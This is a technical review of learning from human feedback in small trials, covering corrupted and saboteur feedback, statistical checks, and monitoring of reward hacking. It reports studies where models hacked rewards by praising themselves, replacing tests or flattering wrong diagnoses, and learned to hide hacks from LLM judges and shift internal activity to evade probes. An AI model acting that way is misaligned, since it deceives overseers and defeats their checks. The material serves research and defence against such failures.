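Some methods have guarantees against corrupted preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe work by Mandal and colleagues, who assume that an attacker controls a share ε of the samples and can change both the clips and the answers. Bukharin and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues allow only flipped answers.

In a small trial, a single saboteur makes ε large. A guarantee for the agent's overall return can also hold even if false answers have reversed a preference in a rare case.

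Shejole and colleagues instead prove that each round of their program improves the fit to the answers and that the process converges, though not necessarily on the truth. Their proof also requires a number of comparisons that grows with the number of workers times the number of items. For the photographs, that product is about 37 million, roughly 150 times the number of comparisons they had.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a more general limit in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes C_s(R(s)), where the corruption function C_s can change the reward differently in each state. (This C is unrelated to the C in policy shaping.) In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

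Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy. If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each possible world, where the true reward is R(s), with one where the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the corruption function makes the observed rewards the same.

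Suppose a robot has ten steps to divide between the kitchen and the shower. In one world, each step in the kitchen is worth 1 and each step in the shower is worth 0. In a second world, the values are swapped. The robot gets the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends x steps in the kitchen, its regret is 10 − x in the first world and x in the second. Its regret is therefore at least 5 in one of them, and more data of the same kind can't lower that minimum.

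Ruling out most kinds of corruption is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues show that even when only two states are corrupt, an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true one can still have nearly the maximum regret. The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the observed reward in the shower is falsely 1, no other observation can correct it.

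Independent sources can contradict a corrupt report. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled when the agent can also learn about a state's reward without being in that state, for instance from a person's careful evaluation. If reports from at most q states are corrupt and the agent can observe a state's reward from more than 2q states, a majority of those reports must be correct. A single source known to be safe would also be enough to learn the state's reward.

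The majority argument works for people as well as states. If at most two raters are saboteurs and the others are always right, five raters per situation are enough. Ten are enough for four saboteurs, the same number that a median of ten can withstand. If honest raters sometimes make mistakes, more honest raters are needed, and they must make different mistakes. Ten people who watch a robot hand through the same camera are closer to one source than to ten. Asking another ten wouldn't help, but an automatic measurement of the grip would add information. Everitt and colleagues say that their assumption suits faulty sensors better than irrational or mistaken people.

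### Dissenters who look like bad raters

A method that protects against outliers can also ignore someone whose needs are different. Suppose ten people train a robot to hand them cups. Nine prefer quick movements, and the tenth, who has a tremor, needs slow ones. Pooling the ratings by their median would make the robot move quickly. The model with a β for each rater may do worse, because it can fit the tenth person's answers only with a negative β. It would then count each of that person's votes for a slow movement as evidence that quick movements are better.

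How to treat a rater who disagrees with the others depends on what they are judging. Whether the robot is holding the cup has one correct answer, so someone who keeps disagreeing is probably mistaken. But when raters judge how fast the robot should move, the one who disagrees may be the only one who knows what a user with a tremor needs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) asks whether designers should remove a rater who gives too many unexpected answers, and whether they should preserve disagreement or average it out. It observes that developers answer these questions in very different ways and often don't give their reasons.

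Medians also don't reflect how strongly people feel. If six people rate an action −0.1 and four rate it +1, the median is −0.1 and the average is +0.34. The average reflects the four people's strong preference, but it would be the same if they were exaggerating, and the designer can't tell which is the case from the ratings alone.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how filtering out inconsistent raters changes a result. In one of their datasets, 100 people rated the harm of various prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. The link between consistency and higher ratings may come partly from how consistency was measured, since a person who gives every prompt 100 never contradicts themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave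 open whether a reward model fitted to the filtered ratings would be better.

They also found that age, politics and other rater characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency, so removing inconsistent raters need not exclude one particular group. Filtering raters by their consistency with themselves is also fairer to dissenters than filtering them by agreement with the majority. The person with the tremor would easily pass a consistency filter by asking for slow movements every time, but so would a saboteur who lied consistently.

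If the agent serves one person at a time, the designer can avoid the conflict by learning a separate reward for each user, though with less data for each. If everyone must share one policy, the experimenter can train it once with the doubtful rater's ratings and once without them. Including that rater hardly matters unless the two policies behave differently. In that case, the pooling rule determines whose preferences count, and the experimenter should say so when reporting the result.

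## Detecting reward hacking and false feedback with few participants

Pooling limits the harm one rater can do, but the experimenter still needs to check whether the agent has gone wrong. This requires a separate measure of the intended goal that is never used in training, because the proxy reward rises with hacking as well as with real progress. For a robot in a grid, the measure could be the share of attempts in which it reaches the water.

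### The proxy reward against the goal

If the proxy reward rises while the goal measure stalls or falls, the agent may be hacking the reward, or it may have learned from false feedback. If the proxy reward falls while the goal measure rises, trainers may be giving less praise to an agent they are happy with. If neither moves, the software may have stopped learning. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a health trial that ran automatic checks for this kind of failure, which researchers otherwise discover only after the trial ends.

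Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used the gap between the two measures to date the start of hacking. One language model judged each answer on its quality, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature, such as praising itself. The total was the proxy reward, and the quality score stood in for the goal. Wang and colleagues tracked

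G = average of (proxy reward − quality score)

along with the share of high-scoring answers that had the feature. With a bonus of 0.5, G reaches 0.1 when a fifth of the answers earn it. They dated hacking from the first training step at which both numbers, averaged over five steps, passed a threshold.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. When the researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds, the detected start moved by 4 steps in one run and by 142 in another, where the change was gradual. Experimenters should therefore set the thresholds before training, since choosing them later could move the start of hacking to a convenient point. Button presses and success rates have no common scale, so it is better to plot them as separate lines than to subtract one from the other.

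The goal measure must detect failures that the proxy misses. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, a model that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, against 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. It scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers (10.5 against 8.5), so an experimenter who used only that test would have seen an improvement.

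A goal measure based on a few attempts is also noisy. Suppose a robot succeeds in eight of ten attempts early on and five of ten later. If its underlying success rate had not changed, a drop at least that large would occur about 17 per cent of the time. A drop from 80 to 50 successes in 100 attempts would be very hard to explain by chance. If a program can measure success, the experimenter can run a frozen copy of the agent 100 times without using participants' time. Choosing the version that scores best on these tests makes them part of the training, so some tests should stay unused until the end.

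### Signs in the agent's behaviour

The software can find positive circuits by logging every state and flagging any return to an earlier one with a net gain of reward. The log must contain the whole state, because a car that rocks between two hills passes the same point repeatedly on its way to the top, but at different speeds. In a small grid, a program can also search the fitted reward model for circuits before the agent finds them. A flagged circuit isn't always a fault, since a cleaning robot may need to go round the same rooms repeatedly.

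A sudden rise in reward can mean that the agent has discovered how to hack it. In five of the six hacked runs by Wang and colleagues, the rewarded feature spread quickly once hacking began. The sixth run rewarded a rigid format that was hard for the model to produce, and the feature took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of high-scoring answers. An alarm for sudden jumps could miss such a slow change. It would also go off when the agent masters the task or a more generous trainer takes over, so the log should record who was giving feedback.

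Averages can hide an agent that manipulates only a few people, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users, so the experimenter should look at the agent's behaviour person by person. That behaviour may also differ because people put the agent in different situations. A cleaner test is to give a frozen copy of the agent the same situations repeatedly and change only the clues about who is present. A reviewer still has to judge whether a difference serves the person, since a personalised agent should, for example, pass a cup slowly to someone with a tremor.

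Blind review can find problems that no one thought to measure. Someone outside the training loop watches clips in random order, without knowing the reward, the date or the participant. Some clips should come from early in training, because a trick may be noticeable only when compared with earlier behavior. Others should be the ones with the highest reward, where tricks are most likely to appear.

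In a blind check by Wang and colleagues, five of the paper's authors rated how strongly the rewarded feature appeared in 120 answers, on a three-point scale. They all agreed on 85 answers and differed by one point on 34 of the other 35. They had studied definitions and examples of each feature beforehand, so their agreement is good evidence that people can recognise a known trick consistently, but not that they would notice an unfamiliar one.

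### How much honest raters differ

An experimenter needs to know how much ordinary raters vary before suspecting an unusual one of giving false feedback. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate clips of simulated robots. Seven rated a robot arm that had to reach a target and stay there, and six rated a one-legged robot that had to hop forwards. The participants chose how many rating classes to use. They could replay clips and were encouraged to skip any they were unsure about.

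Participants sorted the clips into 4 to 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the task's own reward. These differences are not necessarily mistakes, because the instructions for the arm were to prefer slow, controlled movements, and people can weigh slowness and control differently.

Raw ratings are not comparable when participants use different scales. A 3 is the top mark on a scale from 0 to 3 but falls in the bottom third of a scale from 0 to 11. A check that compared raw ratings would flag two people who used these scales even if they had put every clip in the same order. Comparing participants' rankings of the clips avoids this.

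Kharyal and colleagues fitted separate reward models to each person's ratings, using a method that relies only on the order of the rating classes. Hopping robots trained on these models finished with an average return of 1,410 (standard deviation 239 across participants), compared with 724 (standard deviation 364) for an older rating method. Because returns varied with both the participant and the method, a poor agent is weak evidence that its rater was dishonest. Seven of the eight participants had a background in computing or artificial intelligence, and members of the public may well vary more.

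### Checks on the feedback

Each of the usual checks on raters catches a different fault and can flag honest people.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Honest people it may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Random clicking | Consistent lies | People whose standards changed as they saw more clips |
| Items with known answers | Random clicking, reversed scales, crude sabotage | Lies about everything else | People who misread the instructions |
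| Agreement between raters | A lone saboteur | Mistakes and lies that most raters share | People with unusual needs |
| Retraining without each person in turn | Ratings that change the policy | Saboteurs who have the same effect as each other | The most diligent rater, or the only one to rate a situation |
| Response times | Answers that came before the rater could have seen the clip | A patient saboteur | Experts, and people with unreliable connections |

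Repeated items need to be easy. If two clips are so close that a careful rater prefers A only 70 per cent of the time, that rater will give the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, barely above the 0.5 for someone who clicks at random. On an easy pair, where the careful rater is right 95 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.905. With ten repeated easy pairs, flagging anyone with six or fewer matches would catch 83 per cent of random clickers and flag 1 per cent of careful raters. The repeats should be recordings shown separately from live training, because during training people judge a step against the agent's current level and may rate the same step differently as that level changes.

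Ten items with known answers separate the two groups about as well. If the experimenter flags anyone who gets three or more wrong, a random clicker has a 5.5 per cent chance of passing, and a rater who is right 95 per cent of the time has about a 1 per cent chance of being flagged. These items should look like all the others, because a saboteur who recognises them can answer them honestly and lie about the rest.

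Agreement needs a correction for chance. If two people each approve nine clips in ten at random, they agree 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance. For the two random raters, κ is 0. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, report a blind check in which human judgements matched a language model's on 96 per cent of 50 medical answers. Chance agreement was about one half, so κ was 0.92. With only 50 answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the agreement ran from 86.5 to 98.9 per cent.

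Retraining the agent without each person in turn shows whose ratings affect it, but not whose ratings are false. It also requires many training runs, because training is partly random and the same data can produce different agents. Kharyal and colleagues repeated the training five times for each participant. With ten participants, five repeats would mean 55 runs, including five with everyone's data. For live training, the result is only approximate, because without one person's feedback the agent would have behaved differently and the others would have responded to different actions.

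Response times mean little without the length of the clip. The hopping robot's clips ended early if it fell, so an honest rater could have judged those failures almost at once. A slow response doesn't prove that the rater was careful either, since they may have been doing something else.

Using several checks on several people makes false alarms likely. If five independent checks each flag 5 per cent of honest people, ten honest participants will produce 2.5 flags on average, with a 92 per cent chance of at least one. A single flag is therefore a reason to look at the person's answers and ask about them, and it is best to decide before the trial how to respond to flags.

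### When nothing has gone wrong so far

If a fault occurs in a share p of sessions, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence makes this chance 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 30 sessions without a fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. After 12 fault-free sessions, the exact upper limit is 22 per cent; if one of the 12 has a fault, it is 34 per cent. It takes 59 fault-free sessions to bring the limit down to 5 per cent and 299 to reach 1 per cent. A fault that affects one session in twenty has a 54 per cent chance of not appearing in a 12-session trial.

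These limits require independent sessions. Treating 50 ratings from each of twelve people as 600 independent observations makes the limits look much better than they are. Participants who share one learning agent are also not independent, because what the agent learns from Monday's participant affects what it does with Tuesday's. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022) prove in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* that the standard formulas can underestimate the uncertainty in this case. Their corrected formula relies on having many users, so it offers little assurance for a trial with ten.

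A rough calculation gives an idea of the loss. If the results of any two sessions have a correlation ρ, then n sessions carry about as much information about an average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 sessions and a correlation of 0.1, that is about eight. The limit for eight sessions without a fault is 31 per cent instead of 10.

Freezing the agent for a final round of sessions removes the link through learning and stops learning from changing the fault rate. But the result applies only to that agent, and another trained in the same way may behave differently. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied 325 training runs of language models on coding problems. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which at least half of a model's answers were hacks, and this step varied between runs with the same settings. When they used the median from five runs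 to predict the median of five others, the error averaged 24 per cent.

A program they fitted to runs of a smaller model reduced the error to 11 per cent, but the fitting used ten complete runs with labelled hacks, which few small trials would have. Training only one agent can also hide the problem entirely. In an experiment by Wong and colleagues, 60 per cent of the runs on easy problems ended in hacking, so an experimenter who trained only one of those models would have had a 40 per cent chance of seeing none.

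### Looking at the data more than once

People running a trial will want to check it as they go. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees if researchers can decide when to stop based on the data. For example, an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level, repeated after each of five equal batches of data, gives a false alarm about 14 per cent of the time.

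A sequential test allows for repeated looks. One kind works like a series of fair bets. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) gives the running total after n observations as

E = (1 + λ₁D₁) × (1 + λ₂D₂) × … × (1 + λₙDₙ)

where each D is the result of an observation, scaled to average zero if there is no problem, and each λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing that result.

Suppose that the experimenter wants an alarm if more than 10 per cent of sessions are faulty. Let D be 0.9 for a faulty session and −0.1 for a normal one, and let every λ be 2. The total starts at 1, and each faulty session multiplies it by 2.8 and each normal session by 0.8. If exactly 10 per cent of sessions are faulty, the average multiplier is

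0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the total has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The experimenter can check after every session and stop as soon as it does. Three faulty sessions in a row would bring it to 22, and four in the first nine would bring it to just over 20.

This test's guarantee holds as long as the chance of a fault in the next session, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 10 per cent. The sessions don't have to be independent, so an agent that carries lessons from one participant to the next doesn't invalidate the test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same property to let an auditor choose each new case based on earlier results.

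The drawback is that the alarm comes later. If 30 per cent of sessions were faulty, the total would typically need about 20 sessions to reach 20, so many 12-session trials would end without an alarm. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* points out that a test designed for a fixed schedule of looks can be more powerful, so an experimenter who will certainly look only after sessions 10, 20 and 30 may do better with one. Both kinds of test control false alarms, but the absence of an alarm does not show that the agent is safe.

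### Automated monitors during training

A program can watch far more of an agent's behaviour than a person can. Wong and colleagues tested two kinds of monitor on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. One was a larger language model acting as a judge, and the other was a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity. The model could cheat in three tasks, by replacing the tests for its code, by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or by padding a biography with invented facts. These were some of the detection rates before any training against the monitors:

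| Task and monitor | Hacks caught | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Qwen3 235B as judge | 67% | 3.5% |
| Coding, Kimi K2.5 as judge | 87% | 4.7% |
| Coding, probe | 51% | 9.6% |
| Medical chat, Qwen3 235B as judge | 14% | 3.2% |
| Medical chat, probe at a sensitive setting | 75% | 48% |

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when hacking is rare. If 10 of 1,000 coding answers were hacks, the Qwen3 judge would catch about seven of them and wrongly flag about 35 other answers, so five in six alarms would be false.

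Wong and colleagues then penalised the model during training whenever a monitor flagged its answer, repeating each set-up ten times. With the basic judge or probe, most runs on the coding task still ended in hacking, and the model learned to conceal it. The share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 per cent, although the judge had been instructed not to trust such explanations. In the three runs examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training also fell, by 30 to 34 per cent, so keeping a spare judge for a final check gives only limited protection.

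Models trained against a probe first used hacks that the probe already missed. Later, their internal activity shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. A probe fitted to examples of the same hack suppressed hacking, but the internal shift still appeared in new runs. A monitor can therefore become less reliable while visible hacking declines.

Wong and colleagues found that the pattern of a monitor's errors mattered more than their number. Simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time and erred at random did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn.

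When probes flagged the answers, dropping those answers from training instead of penalising them stopped the internal shift, though the model could still use hacks that the probe missed. When judges flagged the answers, dropping them brought no benefit. Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking but encouraged evasion, and in the harshest set-up 40 per cent of runs collapsed into wrong answers.

Results improved when a more sensitive threshold was combined with easier problems and with either a stronger judge or a probe whose flagged answers were dropped. In medical chat, this cut agreement with wrong diagnoses by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. In the biography task, the judge suppressed hacking completely, while the probe reduced it by only 9 points. The sensitive medical probe flagged nearly half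 of all innocent answers, which is tolerable when a computer generates 256 answers per step but not when each clip takes up a participant's time.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, propose preparing the monitor in advance by training one model to find exploits in a fixed reward model and another to recognise them from the reward model's internal activity. Researchers running a small trial could try this before recruiting anyone if they already had a fitted reward model, but the exploits found would be specific to that model, and live trainers may have different weaknesses.

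A monitor that only reads the logs puts no pressure on the agent to evade it. Wang and colleagues gave a language model tools to compare early and late answers, form a hypothesis about the hack and search for when it began. This monitor detected hacking in all six hacked runs, and its best version's estimate of the starting point was off by an average of 20 training steps. Simpler monitors that judged 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time missed three of the six, even when they could see the proxy reward. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure the rate of false alarms. The monitor also worked from complete logs after training had ended, too late to protect any participants.

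## Running and stopping a small trial safely

An alarm protects participants only if someone knows how to respond. Oralytics, a trial of a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, shows how researchers can plan that response in advance and what can still go wrong. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, who each took part for 70 days. Twice a day, a learning algorithm decided whether to send each patient a prompt, such as feedback on their brushing or a chance to win a gift for a charity.

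Participants did not press buttons for praise. Sensors in the toothbrush measured their brushing, and the reward was

R = Q − C

where Q is the quality of the brushing and C is a charge for sending a prompt to someone who has had many recently. Part of the charge applied only to people who were already brushing well. It stood for the risk that too many prompts would make later ones less effective. Everyone's data went into one reward model, which the program updated each Sunday. Because the reward came from behaviour instead of judgments, Oralytics is good evidence about running a learning agent among people but says little about false praise.

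*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) sets a standard called algorithm fidelity, which requires the algorithm to safeguard participants and keep the data useful for later analysis. An algorithm fails the first requirement if it sends people too many prompts, and the second if it loses the probabilities with which it chose them, because researchers need those probabilities to work out whether the prompts helped.

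The standard mainly concerns whether the software works as designed. In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) count malformed data as a failure of learning but leave out problems such as badly chosen starting values. An agent could therefore pass every fidelity check while hacking its reward, so a trial still needs a separate measure of the goal.

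### Ethics review and consent

The Common Rule, the main set of US federal rules on research with people, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Someone paid to pick the better of two robot clips may be giving information only about the robot, and so may not be a subject. If the researchers also estimate that person's reliability, or test whether the agent has changed their opinions, they are collecting information about the rater, who then probably counts as a subject. People who train the agent live nearly always count, because the researchers are studying their interaction with it. An ethics board, not the researchers, should decide who counts as a subject. The Common Rule covers federally funded research, so a company testing its own product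 may fall outside it, though some institutions apply the rule more widely.

Some studies qualify for an exemption for benign behavioural interventions with consenting adults. The interventions must be brief, harmless and painless, and unlikely to offend people or do them lasting harm. Fifteen minutes of training a Tetris agent would probably qualify. A chatbot that learns from its users' approval is a harder case, because no one can promise that it won't learn to say something harmful.

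When researchers ask for consent, the Common Rule requires them to describe the foreseeable risks and to let people leave without penalty. But a description of a learning agent that is accurate on the first day may be wrong a month later. A consent form can instead describe the limits that hold whatever the agent learns, and explain that other people's feedback will change how it behaves. If the agent starts doing something the form doesn't cover, the researchers should pause the trial and ask participants for consent again. The form should also explain what happens to the feedback of people who leave, because deleting their ratings doesn't remove their effect on a policy that has already learned from them.

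Raters who may see harmful outputs need to know what kind to expect, and they should be able to skip any item without losing pay. The software should log each skip as a missing rating, and someone should review the skipped items, so that the agent can't raise its score by producing outputs that critical raters skip.

Larger clinical trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, a group independent of the researchers that reviews results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. The US National Institutes of Health requires a monitoring plan for every clinical trial it funds, but the form of monitoring depends on the risk. For a trial in which a dozen people train an agent, one independent person with access to the raw logs may be enough.

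If the agent supports medical decisions, a reporting guideline called DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in live care. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, its four concerns are clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials, and 151 experts were consulted. The checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. Two companion guidelines cover the trial's protocol (SPIRIT-AI) and the report of its results (CONSORT-AI), as *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains.

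DECIDE-AI lists what researchers should report, but it has no rules on whether a study may go ahead or when it must stop. One item covers any changes to the system during the study, including when and why they were made. A learning agent changes at every update, so it would be sensible to report a dated list of saved versions with the data used to train each.

### Tests, limits and fallbacks before launch

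The Oralytics team designed its algorithm using data from an earlier study, which *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* describes as covering 32 people over 28 days. The team then ran a pilot with ten participants in spring 2023. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) takes a similar approach to an exercise programme, comparing algorithms in a simulator built from an earlier trial. Of the 43 people who had completed that trial's active phase, the researchers excluded eight for lack of data and seven for persistently high scores on one survey measure. The simulator is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would treat people like those 15, and it can't show a reaction that none of the earlier participants had.

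The designers kept the probability of sending a prompt away from 0 and 1. With limits of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, a participant would receive between 0.4 and 1.6 prompts a day on average, whatever the algorithm learned. The limits also ensured that the data would include decisions both to send and not to send, which the final analysis had to compare. In the trial, prompts went out at about 34 per cent of decision times.

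They also wrote three fallback procedures, for use when something broke:

- If a phone couldn't get a new schedule of prompts, it used the last one it had saved. The software made a fresh schedule every morning for 70 days ahead. It based the first two weeks on what it knew about the participant and chose each later prompt with a probability of one half.
- If the software couldn't make a personalised schedule, it chose every prompt with a probability of one half.
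- If data were missing or malformed, the software stored them but left them out of the next update.

In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say they didn't want to improvise during the trial because NIH policy required them to register it in advance. Changes made along the way would also leave other scientists unsure what the participants had received. The software saved the random seeds, code versions and probabilities behind each decision so that the team could reconstruct it later.

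Oralytics can safely fall back on choosing at random because sending a prompt and not sending one are both harmless, but doing the same with a robot arm would be dangerous. Limiting an action's probability also doesn't help when the action must never happen.

### Blocking actions by hand

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether a person could prevent such actions while an agent learned to play Atari games. The overseer, one of two co-authors, watched each frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the overseer substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the overseer's decisions took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

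The researchers defined the catastrophes themselves and chose ones that a player can avoid at the last moment. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well.

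The classifier failed in Road Runner, where the agent could hack the reward by dying at the right moment. This let it repeat part of the first level, which earned it more points than the second. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, and the classifier did not detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the classifier, which cut the average rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

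Penalties without blocking were not enough in any of the games. In Pong, the agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone, gradually forgot the penalty, and had to enter the zone again to relearn it. A block therefore has to stay in place even after the agent seems to have learned what to avoid.

The overseer's time is the product of three numbers: the seconds needed per observation, the observations per catastrophe, and the catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. For Pong, this was

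0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds

or about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes might attempt one in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would then take 110 days. The safer the agent, the longer it takes to teach the classifier what danger looks like.

Those figures are less discouraging for a small trial, where a person can watch every session and no classifier has to take over. Speed is the greater problem, because a person who needs 0.8 seconds per observation can't block the actions of a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds. Limits on the robot's actions therefore have to be built into the hardware or a separate controller.

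Later robotics work has moved towards automating the overseer. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system in which a second learning agent decides when to intervene, with human takeover as a backstop. It also describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of a human takeover as a negative reward. This uses the overseer's effort efficiently, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid being stopped, which it could do by behaving better or by hiding trouble from the overseer.

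### Alarms during the trials

The Oralytics team graded problems by urgency. Red problems harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data and need immediate attention. Yellow ones prevent the algorithm from learning or personalising its choices. Green ones need only a written record, so that analysts can account for them later. A fallback can turn a red problem into a yellow one, because participants still receive prompts while engineers look for the fault.

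The software emailed the engineers when a check failed, and staff looked at a dashboard every day. The most important check was whether anyone had received far too many or too few prompts. In 2024, Trella and colleagues described this check as part of the code, but according to their 2026 paper, staff did this and the other red checks by hand because there had been too little time to automate them. Neither account includes a case of the algorithm sending too many or too few prompts.

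The published list of faults that affected the learning software has seven entries.

| Date | Fault | Participants affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Couldn't read the database | 1 | Random schedule |
| 16–17 November | Learning software down | 23 | Schedule saved on the phone |
| 17 November | Couldn't read the database | 1 | Random schedule |
| 25–30 November | No data on app use | 1 | Data left out of the update |
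| 15–16 December | No data on app use | 1 | Data left out of the update |
| 24–25 January 2024 | Learning software down | 24 | Schedule saved on the phone |
| 21 February | Couldn't read the database | 5 | Random schedule |

Multiplying people by days gives 109 participant-days, about 2 per cent of the trial's 5,530. The fallbacks therefore worked with little loss to the learning. They can also hide a fault because participants notice nothing, so a trial should limit how long it may run on fallbacks.

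As more people joined the trial, the learning software exceeded the permitted number of data requests and began to receive empty replies. A ten-person pilot is unlikely to reveal this kind of fault. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team never found the cause of the database failures during the trial.

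The automatic checks on the algorithm also missed a fault elsewhere in the system. Staff noticed on the dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The program that passed the algorithm's schedules to the phones hadn't waited long enough for them and had sent some participants blank ones. Engineers fixed this on the next business day. The team graded the fault green because the algorithm itself had worked, although red alarms are meant for problems that leave participants without prompts. Grading faults by their effect on participants would be safer than grading them by which component failed.

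The researchers who ran MiWaves, a 30-day trial of an app to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults, had more time to prepare and checked for more specific faults. On the first day, they removed some participants they had found to be fraudulent, but the learning software did not receive the updated list. It then mixed up participants, so one could get the treatment chosen for another. The teams fixed this within a day. Removing a dishonest participant therefore needs testing in advance, like any other change to the system.

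The MiWaves server also ran short of memory twice, crashing the learning software and its database. The team added more memory and a new red alarm, which went off once before the trial ended. They could hardly have listed every fault beforehand, but they had a procedure for adding new ones to the list.

### What came to light afterwards

Oralytics lost the most data to problems that are not in the list of seven faults. The software saved seven participants' data incorrectly, which left 72 participants for the analysis by Trella and colleagues. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, left out ten participants because synchronisation problems made messages arrive outside the intended 70 days. A trial of 12 that lost the same share would lose one or two participants.

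Gullapalli and colleagues also found that many prompts came too late. The app timed them by the brushing habits participants reported at the start, and never updated those times. In 47.6 per cent of the half-days with both a prompt and a brushing session, the person had already brushed when the prompt arrived. A late prompt can't have affected that session, so the brushing data were little help in judging whether it worked. This could have happened with every component running correctly, and checking only that the prompts had gone out would not have revealed it.

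To find out whether the algorithm had learned anything, Trella and colleagues compared the real trial with simulations. For each of several situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation. When people brushed poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before, the algorithm's preference for sending an evening prompt grew more than chance would explain. Its preference also seemed to grow in a similar morning situation, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance. Without this comparison, the researchers could easily have reported both patterns as discoveries.

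A second Oralytics trial is under way. Its software learns only when to send prompts. It sends each one with a fixed probability of one half, which was the first trial's fallback. Among the first 20 people to finish, the learned times fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8 per cent of half-days, compared with 48.8 per cent for the times participants had given. Gullapalli and colleagues call these results preliminary.

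### A protocol for twelve participants

Suppose 12 people each spend an hour with a robot arm that is learning to hand them cups, and they use a button to praise or criticise each handover. In the table, "established" means researchers already use the measure in clinical trials or used it in Oralytics. "Inferred" means the measure follows from the failures described so far, but no trial has tested it.

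| Measure | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions | A separate controller caps the arm's speed and force, whatever the agent chooses | Limits established; values depend on the robot |
| Influence of each person | Average each person's ratings first, and give the starting values the weight of three people | Inferred |
| Updates | Update after every three participants, never during a session | Scheduled updates established; groups of three inferred |
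| Saved versions | Keep the policy, data, code and random seeds from every update | Records established; returning to an old version inferred |
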